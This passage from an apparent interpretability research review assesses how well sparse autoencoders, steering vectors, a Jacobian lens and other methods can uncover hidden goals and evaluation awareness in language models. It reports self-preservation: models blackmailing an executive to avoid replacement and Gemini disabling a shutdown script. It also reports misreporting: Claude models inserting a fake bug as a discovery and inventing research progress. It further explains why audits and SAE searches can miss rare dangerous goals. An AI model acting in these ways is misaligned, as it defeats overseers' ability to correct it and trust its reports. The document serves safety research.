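| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 tempting scenarios, steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model talk less about tests, but for most vectors it led to misconduct in 5% of cases or fewer, and for some in none. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength also led to no misconduct. The 8–9% rate is the highest of 14 measurements, so it probably overstates the true rate for that vector. If each vector had a true rate of 3% and the measurements were independent, the highest of the 14 would typically be about 6%.

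Google DeepMind says that the best method was a steering vector from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and concludes that SAEs did not beat steering. The system card supports a more even conclusion. In longer tests with an automated auditor, two vectors stood out for causing several kinds of concerning behaviour: the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content, and the contrast between a fictional and a real scenario. The comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic gave the latents a standard length but scaled the labelled vectors by a constant that left their lengths unequal. A vector could have done better because it was longer.

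This investigation could have started with a labelled method, since the model's output kept mentioning tests. Google DeepMind says the steering work began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The SAE comparison made the hypothesis more credible and supplied more directions to try, but the case doesn't show that anyone needed an SAE to find the problem.

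Anthropic also compared versions of the model without reading their activations. This method, called logit difference amplification, changes the scores from which a model chooses its next token:

amplified score = final score + α × (final score − earlier score)

If a token scores 2 in the final model and 1 in the earlier one, then α = 1 raises its score to 3. This amplifies any tendency that training had strengthened, whether or not anyone has named it. In the tempting scenarios, the amplified model recognised tests more often, and often earlier. In others it became noticeably blunt, sometimes offering users a "reality check", which the team interpreted as a side effect of reducing sycophancy. The method revealed this bluntness without labels and without anyone asking for it, although it appeared in ordinary text that anyone could read.

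The return of some misconduct has more than one possible explanation. A vector might mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so steering against it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but does not rule it out. In a separate test without steering, the activity of the four latents predicted misconduct better than chance, though only weakly. The audit therefore supports a modest causal role for evaluation awareness. Even with the most effective steering, the final model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the tempting scenarios.

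By 2026, auditors were expected to check models for evaluation awareness. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The company has so far found only modest effects on behaviour. A labelled vector is well suited to this kind of check because researchers were measuring a known concept in a new model.

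### Explanations found by reading

Google DeepMind explained Gemini's shutdown resistance by reading the model's reasoning, without using its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that asking for the next one would at some point trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

Gemini complied fully once the prompt gave shutdown priority. This is good evidence that confusion over conflicting instructions mattered, and it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning reflecting its true motives. But a model with a weak preference for staying on might also comply once the instruction was clear enough, so the test doesn't completely rule out such a preference. The result also may not extend to other models. Google DeepMind mentions follow-up work by Palisade, a research organisation, in which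 some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted despite the clearer instruction.

A probe for self-preservation could have tested one explanation for Gemini's behaviour, but somebody would have had to think of confusion as an alternative before building a probe for it. The team found that alternative by reading transcripts, which took very little effort. An SAE might also have found it, but the team considered such methods resource-intensive to apply to a frontier model and did not need one.

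Reading transcripts can also be useful when there is no incident to explain. Google DeepMind's researchers read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning that anything learned in this stage should show up there. They found some evaluation awareness and something they had not been looking for, which they called model frustration. In one transcript the model wrote, "My trust in reality is fading." Nanda said the transcripts contained a lot of weird material. The finding describes what the model wrote but does not establish what caused it. The team says the work was much less productive before it had chosen specific questions, such as whether training causes evaluation awareness, so even this open-ended search benefited from a known concept.

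Comparing two models' predictions can direct attention to the interesting parts of a transcript. Google DeepMind describes a project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin on what reasoning training teaches a model. At each token, they measured how far the reasoning model's predictions differed from those of the base model it came from, using the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p · ln(p / q)

The sum is over every possible next token, where p is the probability the reasoning model gives the token and q is the probability the base model gives it. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.01 for "Wait", that token adds about 2 to the total, while a token to which both models give the same probability adds nothing.

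Most of the large differences fell at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over an earlier step. The base model was fairly good at continuing from such a word, which suggested that it could already backtrack but did not do so at the right points. To test this, the researchers let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to steer it into backtracking. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers made the discovery from output probabilities, without anyone having labelled backtracking in advance.

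Reading and comparing outputs can miss a bias or other reason behind a model's decision when the model doesn't mention it. Researchers can sometimes uncover the reason by changing one detail of the input, such as an applicant's name, and checking whether the decision changes. However, a person or a language model first has to propose which detail to change.

### Words that never reach the answer

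In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a method aimed at unspoken reasoning. Their Jacobian lens assigns each token in the model's vocabulary a direction without using labelled examples. The team takes an activation x at some layer and measures how a small change in it would affect the final layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaged over 1,000 prompts, these effects form a matrix J, and the lens computes

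token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J x))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are those that the activation tends, averaged over many contexts, to make the model say at some point. They may appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens resembles a very long list of labelled concepts, except that the vocabulary determines the list and nobody writes examples for it. Researchers can therefore use the lens without a hypothesis about what a model is hiding. However, the list has no separate entry for a concept without a word, and Gurnee and colleagues note that each direction stands for a single token, although many important concepts take several.

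Some cases began with misconduct that was already visible. During the audit before Claude Opus 4.6's release, for instance, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a false one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the point where the model changed its plan, and "fake" before any such word appeared in its text. These readings may help explain how the decision arose, but the deception was already visible in the transcript.

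The lens also helped explain a more puzzling omission by Claude Opus 4.5. The model searched the web for recent interpretability research, and an automated auditor returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and made up research progress instead. While the model read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. Prompt injection is a known concept, so a suitable probe might have given the same reading, but the researchers would first have had to think of prompt injection as an explanation for this transcript.

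The team also returned to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using scenarios in which the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers picked 28 such tokens from the readouts and removed their directions from the activations. The share of responses that explicitly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180, or about 7%. This result was similar to that of the original audit, which had used a different method to find the directions. By the time of this experiment, however, the researchers expected to find evaluation awareness.

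Their least expected readouts came from experiments on how the model monitors itself. In one, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. The team then wrote the start of the model's reply, making it pick the option it had not preferred. Immediately after this, the word "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the lens, much more than when the team wrote in the preferred option. Yet the model went on to argue for the option it had been given in 88% of cases, and stopped without adding anything in 11%.

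This case comes closer than the earlier ones to being an example of something that is active inside a model but leaves no recognisable trace in its output. It isn't a pure example, because the researchers had deliberately created a conflict and could have trained a probe to distinguish preferred from dispreferred options. The probe would have detected a difference, but it would not have produced the word "BUT" as a description of it. The results also don't show that the signal affects anything the model does.

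In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about a particular concept while it copied out a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure, but they acknowledge that the word could be a response to the instruction itself, and they have no evidence that the failure causes it. The unsupervised method produced a surprising observation, but explaining it requires an experiment that separates the two possibilities.

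The lens also detected "reward" and "bias" in the model from the 2025 auditing game, including on prompts unrelated to the model's planted goal. The team doesn't claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the representations it can read. A well-practised form of misconduct might run automatically and never appear in those representations.

### Searches that found nothing

These investigations became known because they found something, so they don't show how often a similar search ends with a list of latents for punctuation, or with a hypothesis that fails its first test. Ten discoveries would be much more impressive from 12 searches than from 500, and the published papers don't report how many searches were run for any of the methods.

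Failures appear to be common. Nanda says that most things researchers could try are unfruitful, and his team aims to judge within two weeks whether a direction is worth pursuing. Google DeepMind describes an Anthropic-supervised project on what the assistant character is, in which researchers tried various approaches for a month or two before finding something interesting: the first principal component of the model's activations seemed to track how far the model was behaving as an assistant. Google DeepMind also attributes some of the Anthropic team's success to being among the first to study the internals of new models, where there is more left to find. A team using the same tools on older models might do worse.

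A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the comparison of latents found none related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic took this as some evidence against strategic deception but called the experiments "far from airtight". The result would be more reassuring if researchers knew how often the same comparison detects deception when it is present. They can estimate this rate by planting goals in models, but the estimate applies only to goals like the ones they plant. Nobody yet has the known cases needed to calculate a rate for goals that arise in ordinary training.

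## Checks on what unsupervised methods return and what they miss

An unsupervised method may also miss a concept that can't be found with labels. It may return a different concept, or never form a direction for the one that matters. Researchers ran into the first problem while searching for truth, a concept that people already have a name for.

### A search for truth that found Alice's opinion

A language model may write something false even though its activations contain the right answer. Training a probe to find that answer from labelled examples is hard when people don't know the right labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced contrast-consistent search, which uses no truth labels in training. The method relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear-cut question.

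For each question they wrote two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". From each activation they subtracted the average over all texts with the same answer, so that the words "Yes" and "No" no longer separated the two sets. A linear probe then converted each activation into a probability that the text was true, p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text. Training minimised the average of

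loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency condition, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet this condition by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

The method's accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When prompts contained wrong answers to earlier questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall.

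Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many properties besides truth satisfy the same condition. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss on every question, although it sorts questions by whether they mention an animal, regardless of the answers. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute this function or that training would find it. A property shared by both texts in a pair moves both of a linear probe's scores in the same direction, so the probe can compute this function only if the activations represent the property in combination with the answer.

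The team showed in experiments that this can happen. They asked DeepMind's model Chinchilla to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random to be positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search then accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. Principal component analysis and clustering failed in the same way, while a probe trained with labels still worked well. In another test, the team ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, and many runs of the search sorted the reviews perfectly by that word.

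Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the proposed answer, rather than representing her belief. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect became as clear only when Alice was more emphatic. Even so, the method returned whatever was most prominent once the difference between "yes" and "no" was removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the original method as implicitly assuming that knowledge is the second most salient feature.

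Alice's opinion would have been a legitimate find in an open-ended search, but it would be a mistake to call it the model's knowledge. An SAE avoids part of this problem because it returns many directions, so truth doesn't have to be the most prominent one. But someone must still choose among them, and Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, all of which are consistent in the way knowledge is. A search for goals could go wrong in the same way, since a model that writes convincing villains presumably represents their goals too.

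### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs recovered a fixed set of concepts from a model, two SAEs trained on the same activations should return much the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

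Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

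SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

This instability mainly hurts discovery through omission, because a single run will miss many interpretable latents that another would have found. One remedy is to train several SAEs and search all of them. But when Paulo and Belrose compared nine, about 35% of each SAE's latents still appeared in none of the others. Across all nine, roughly 103,000 latents were found only once, so searching them all means reading far more latents with no sign that the set is complete.

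### A latent for S that misses "short"

Sparsity can distort a latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied which latents represent the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that begin with S, but it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", is active instead.

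The second latent, 1085, supplies the missing information. Its decoder direction has only about a fifth of the first latent's cosine with a probe for "starts with S", but the latent is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes roughly the same amount along the probe's direction. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to identify the first letter, and that effect disappeared when the team first removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction.

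Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Because "short" always begins with S, an SAE can represent both facts with one latent, which incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than keeping two active. They proved that absorption lowers the loss when one concept always accompanies another, and found it in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it.

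A latent for deception could have the same kind of gap. If the model often deceives in one setting, a latent for that setting might absorb the general concept, and the deception latent would be inactive there. Someone monitoring only the deception latent would then miss the deception in that setting. Reading through all the latents might work better, because the specific latent could reveal a setting that nobody had thought of. Absorption is therefore a bigger problem for monitoring, or for claiming that a concept is absent, than for finding new hypotheses.

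### What the reconstruction omits

An SAE's latents account for only part of each activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the rest, the reconstruction error x − x̂, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). If the error consisted only of concepts that the dictionary had no room for, it should shrink toward zero as SAEs get larger.

The results supported this only in part. Larger SAEs had smaller errors, but the passages they reconstructed worst were mostly the same as for smaller SAEs. A linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error. The rest, which no linear function could predict, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of two Gemma models as the SAEs grew at a fixed sparsity. A new SAE trained on this nonlinear part reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable latents, so the nonlinear part probably contains fewer concepts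 that a larger dictionary would pick up.

The error still affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues put each of its two parts into the model's computation, both made the predictions worse in proportion to their size. If a hidden goal's direction lies mostly in the error, no search through the latents will find the goal, however good their descriptions are. A probe on the full activation could still detect it, but only after someone had specified the goal to look for.

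### Interpretable latents from random networks

SAEs can produce well-described latents even from a model that has learned nothing, though researchers often take such latents as a sign that the SAE has found what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the resulting latents scored about as well as descriptions of latents from trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token had a new random input vector.

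That control suggests that much of the structure comes from the text. A concept such as "serendipitous" is rare in text whether or not a network has learned anything about it, and a random network may preserve enough of this pattern for an SAE to recover. But in trained models, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those from random networks mostly kept responding to one or a few. A latent that responds to many different expressions of one idea is therefore better evidence of learning than a high description score.

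Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. With decoder directions fixed at random values, the best single latent for a known concept still classified texts with 70% accuracy, the same as in a fully trained SAE. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. The SAE with fixed directions was worse at editing facts in the model and much worse at reconstruction, explaining 58% of the variance in one comparison, against 85% for the trained SAE.

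A milder version let each direction move until its cosine with the random starting point fell to 0.8. It came close to full training on all these tests, and its descriptions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for full training. But at that cosine, a direction can have a learned component of length 0.6, so these directions were only partly random. The comparison shows that the usual scores don't prove an SAE has found the model's own concepts, but it doesn't show that training an SAE achieves nothing.

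### Why a dangerous goal might be too rare

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to count how many an SAE recovered. The directions were active at different rates, from about one example in 16 to one in 316,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them frequently active ones. The best design, TopK, recovered 43%.

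The training loss explains the preference. If a concept has strength a and is active on a share f of the examples, leaving it out adds about f·a² to the average squared error. At equal strength, leaving out the most common direction in the experiment adds about 20,000 times as much error as leaving out the rarest. Engels and colleagues cite similar evidence from a real model, where Templeton and colleagues found that how often chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occur predicts whether SAEs learn them.

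The artificial setting may exaggerate how much real SAEs miss. It had about 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, whereas the team's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B used one for every 7 to 29. But the artificial directions were active independently, and correlations in real text create further difficulties such as absorption.

A dangerous goal may well be among the rare concepts. A goal that often caused harm would probably show up in ordinary testing, and developers would try to train it away. One that survived might operate only when the model had an unusual opportunity, such as access to the code that trains its successor. Researchers also usually train SAEs on general text, where the model mostly predicts other people's words and has little occasion to pursue goals of its own.

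Suppose a goal is active in one conversation in a million, and conversations average 1,000 tokens. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE for a real model on 500 million tokens, which would be equivalent to 500,000 conversations. The expected number of conversations involving the goal would be 0.5, too few to expect even an ideal SAE to form a latent for it.

Researchers can improve the odds by running the model on text where a goal would be relevant, such as simulated chances to sabotage research. They then have to guess when the goal would matter, but not what it is. A dangerous goal may also consist of common concepts. OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent came from an SAE trained on ordinary pre-training text, yet it helped explain a behaviour that only appeared after fine-tuning. A search is more likely to succeed if the model reuses common concepts than if it has learned a new direction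 that is rarely active.

### Giraffes from a model that knows only shapes

Even a frequent and easily described latent may not be something the model computes with. In a thought experiment from an online debate about SAEs, a network draws animals on request. Its first 30 layers reduce the request to 50 numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next 30 layers draw a picture from those numbers alone, without using the concept of a giraffe. If someone sets the 50 numbers to describe a unicorn, the network will draw a unicorn, even if it was never trained on one.

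An SAE trained on the later layers might still return latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". The L1 penalty favours this for the same reason it can merge flattery with length in the toy example. If a giraffe involves 50 independent properties of strength 1, separate latents incur a penalty of 50λ, while a single combined latent incurs only about 7λ. The SAE would accurately describe what people had asked for, but it would hide the geometry the model uses to draw it. Someone who suspected that size mattered could use labels to find its direction, so the labelled method would reveal more of the mechanism here.

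A participant in the same debate replied that language models differ from this network because they do a huge number of tasks, roughly one at a time. A dictionary with limited room cannot hold entries for 1,000 animals for drawing and as many special cases for everything else, so learning the 50 shared properties may work better. This is plausible, but limited room matters less as dictionaries grow, and rare concepts seem to require large dictionaries.

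In the 2025 auditing game, the SAE had latents for separate biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. This resembles finding the animals without the shapes, but the SAE may instead lack such a latent because it wasn't trained on relevant text.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied what latents do instead of what activates them. They removed the same latent in many contexts and compared how the model's token scores changed. Few latents had one consistent effect. Latents used to recall a city's country tended to have more structured effects, though usually along several directions. Latents used to copy or follow a rule had scattered effects, as one would expect if they pass on whatever word the prompt supplies. A goal may work more like a rule than a fact, and researchers would then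 need to test a candidate latent in many situations before saying what it does.

### Better dictionaries and the case for real features

Better designs might fix some of these faults. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest of the nested dictionaries has to reconstruct activations without help from the rest. If it contains a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", the general latent should have to cover "short" as well, and this should limit absorption. In the vision experiments, this design found more of the withheld classes. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, however, it was among the designs that recovered under a tenth of the directions. It found slightly more of the moderately frequent directions but missed some of the most common ones. Hoang and colleagues also tested a Matryoshka SAE, and its latents, too, rarely had a single consistent effect.

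Defenders of SAEs can also accept many of the faults and argue, as Peng, Movva and colleagues do, that discovery tolerates imperfect latents. This is a good answer to absorption, weak detection and unstable latents, but only if some latent points towards the concept.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more ambitious reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, which they call atoms. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions for one input. They also prove that, with suitable sparsity and data, progressively larger dictionaries recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common.

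They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A tiny vocabulary might include the word "sidewalktree", but the speaker would need an awkward phrase like "nosidewalk sidewalktree" to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" soon become more efficient.

The theory predicts that SAEs will agree more than the seed experiments suggest, at least on common concepts. SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents were trained on two large embedding models. In SAEs with around 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger size. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Some general concepts that disappeared as the SAEs grew returned in even larger ones, so some gaps may be temporary.

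This is encouraging evidence that SAEs find something stable, but the experiments used embedding models, which represent whole texts, and did not examine a chat model's activations while it decides what to do. Paulo and Belrose's results also fit the theory only partly. The most frequently active latents appeared under every seed and the rarest under only one, but many unshared latents were more active than shared ones.

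Even if the theory is right, an SAE captures rare concepts last. Suppose a concept's prevalence is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the hundredth most common concept is a hundredth as common as the first. Capturing concepts 100 times rarer would then take a dictionary 100 times as large, so an SAE with 131,072 latents would need about 13 million.

### What an empty search means

No study above measures how much reassurance an empty search should give, but the arithmetic is simple. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the model has a hidden goal, and let s be the chance that the search would find such a goal if it existed. If a search of a harmless model always comes back empty, then after an empty search

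probability of a hidden goal = q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

The table starts from a probability of 10%.

| Chance that the search would find the goal | Probability of a hidden goal after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 24% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

An SAE search finds the goal only if the goal is active in the text, the SAE forms a latent for it, the latent's description is roughly right, and somebody notices. If each step has a 70% chance of success given the earlier ones, the search succeeds about 24% of the time, so an empty result is only weak evidence that the goal is absent. Searching the same dictionary again adds little if it lacks the latent. New seeds, different text or a different method would add more, because they are less likely to fail for the same reason.

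Researchers can estimate s with planted goals, ideally ones that become active at known rates. The estimate would be less informative about goals that are rarer or that people would struggle to describe, and researchers cannot measure s for a goal nobody has imagined.

Negative results are thus most informative about known concepts, where a probe with a measured miss rate can often provide them too. When a search does find a candidate, researchers can test it without knowing how many others the search missed. If a search for hidden goals finds nothing, it shows only that this dictionary, on this text, produced no latent that anyone recognised as a hidden goal. Researchers would need other evidence to conclude that the model has no such goal.

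## Which safety uses require discovery

Most safety work does not need proof that a model has no hidden goal. Someone who wants to block requests for help with cyberattacks already knows what to look for, but someone auditing a new model before release may not. The table compares six uses, starting with whether the analyst supplies the concept or the analysis has to find it.

| Use | Concept | Can people make labels? | Can black-box methods supply the hypothesis? | Cost of a miss |
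|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for a named misuse | Input | Yes | Not needed | One harmful request gets through |
| Suppressing a named trait | Input | Usually, from contrasting prompts | Not needed | The trait persists, usually in plain view |
| Removing a named influence that no available data isolate | Input | Not from the task's own data, but sometimes from other texts | Often, but they may offer no way to remove the influence | The model keeps relying on the wrong cue, and tests on similar data don't show it |
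| Explaining an observed oddity | Output | For the oddity, but not for its cause | Often | A fix that fails |
| Auditing a model before release without a suspect | Output | Only for concepts on somebody's list | Only if the goal affects what the model writes or does | Release of a model with a harmful goal |
| Showing that no dangerous goal exists | Output, for every concept in the model | Only for goals people have thought of | No | False assurance, which may lead people to drop other safeguards |

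### Named misuses and named traits

Monitoring for a named misuse depends least on discovery. Experts can label harmful requests, as they did for Google's Gemini probes, and a request disguised in a way they didn't anticipate is still an example of a misuse they have named. Developers can also usually recover from a miss. If a monitor misses 10% of attacks and its misses are independent, an attacker who tries ten wordings has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. But the monitor will flag about nine of the ten, which gives the developer a reason to suspend the account and new examples for the next training set.

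Suppressing a named trait, such as flattery, does not require discovery. A few contrasting prompts are enough to compute a steering vector, and a plain instruction may work without one. If the method fails, users will probably notice the flattery in the text they read.

Evaluation awareness is an exception, because a failed attempt to suppress it can look like a success. Google DeepMind notes that some of the vectors that stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests led to no blackmail. A team that had tried only one of these might have concluded that the model's good behaviour was genuine. The researchers therefore had to explore many directions to find the right one, but for a concept they had already named.

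### Influences that no available data isolate

Marks estimated that unknown unknowns account for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value, a personal judgement not based on any calculation. He suspected that Nanda and a DeepMind colleague attributed nearly all of the value to unknown unknowns, whereas he attributed most of it to cases where researchers lack data that isolate the part of a model's thinking they want to oversee.

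One of his examples is a model that learns from human approval, which might learn to give either the answer it believes or the answer it expects the human to believe. Both habits earn the same reward when the human is right, but when the human is wrong, the human rewards the second. Researchers can easily name the second habit, but they can't rely on the human's labels to distinguish it from honesty.

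Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a small version of the problem from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a classifier on activations from the small language model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the labels perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

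The classifier got the profession right in 61.9% of the test biographies, and its answers matched gender in 87.4%. Let c be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and d its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Then

(c + d) / 2 = 0.619 and (c + 1 − d) / 2 = 0.874

which gives about 99% for c but only 25% for d. The classifier had mostly learned gender.

The team's method, called SHIFT, starts by estimating how much the classifier relies on each SAE latent. Let a be the latent's activity on a biography, and let m be the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Switching the latent off changes m by roughly

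effect ≈ −a × (slope of m with respect to a)

If a is 2 and the slope is −0.5, m rises by 1, so the latent was helping the classifier get the right answer. A single pass back through the network gives the slopes for all latents, which avoids switching off each one in turn. The team used a slower but more accurate version that takes the slope at ten points between a and zero, and identified 67 influential latents.

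A person then examines each of these latents, reading the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more or less likely, and decides whether it is relevant to the task. The team judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including latents that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies with those latents still set to zero.

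In the table, a gender score near 50% is ideal, because the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier gets wrong most often.

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
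| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck probe uses only how closely each biography's representation matches a set of named concepts, so it also works without data that separate gender from profession. Human judgement of the latents was reliable. When the team instead used the balanced data to choose which 55 latents to remove, accuracy on profession was the same as for SHIFT without retraining, and accuracy on the worst group was lower, at 62.9%. The team gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons.

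Marks and colleagues stress that people don't need to know the unwanted influence before using SHIFT, so they could learn about the influence of gender from SHIFT itself. Marks later gave this less weight, saying he was not sure that interpretability is useful for discovering such a correlation. He was impressed that SHIFT can remove the correlation, once someone knows about it, without labelled data that isolate gender.

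### Deleting the words instead

A much simpler method works about as well on this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training an ordinary probe on what remains. At layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% on the worst group. At layer 4, where Marks and colleagues trained their classifier, deletion reached 86.5%, slightly less than SHIFT without retraining. Someone who had only the biased biographies might not have known that layer 1 would work better.

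The same post divides SHIFT's 55 latents into 10 that act on the model's input embeddings, which represent individual tokens, and 45 from later stages. Removing only the 10 gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. Removing only the 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from recognising particular words. A commenter on the post worries that SHIFT might fail in exactly the cases where deleting words fails.

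Although this result made Marks less confident in SHIFT, he still thought that interpretability could solve this kind of problem when almost no other technique had a chance. Deleting words wouldn't help separate what a model believes from what its human rater believes, because no list of words distinguishes the two. Whether SHIFT would help is unknown. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* mentions promising follow-ups on more complex datasets, but none that separated concepts relevant to safety, such as sycophancy and correctness in a reward model. It proposes using SHIFT to improve a deception probe, or to distinguish models that behave identically in training but have different aims.

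### Whether the missing data could be made

The reply to Marks is that researchers could put the same effort into making the missing data. This is clearly right for Bias in Bios, where the data existed and the team had left them out on purpose.

It is less clear whether better data would be enough for evaluation awareness. Google DeepMind says that they often are, but that sufficiently realistic tests are very difficult to construct. For example, a model can recognise text written by another language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce tests. At least one safety problem that the pragmatists consider important therefore resembles the cases Marks has in mind.

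Researchers could easily write a pair of prompts contrasting a test with real use, but they lacked realistic tests. When flattery and length always coincide in the toy example, the data give the combined direction u + v. If a researcher can get v, the length direction, from unrelated texts, subtracting it leaves u without rebalancing the dataset. A labelled vector can thus remove a named influence, provided the model represents that influence the same way in both settings.

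The same approach might work for human approval. Researchers could collect easy questions on which raters make known mistakes, use them to find a direction for "what the rater believes", and remove that direction when the model answers hard questions. As with deception probes, it is uncertain whether the direction would transfer. If it didn't, or if nobody could write even crude examples, an SAE might supply the direction instead. That would be a reason to use an unsupervised method, but it wouldn't be discovery, because somebody would already have named the concept.

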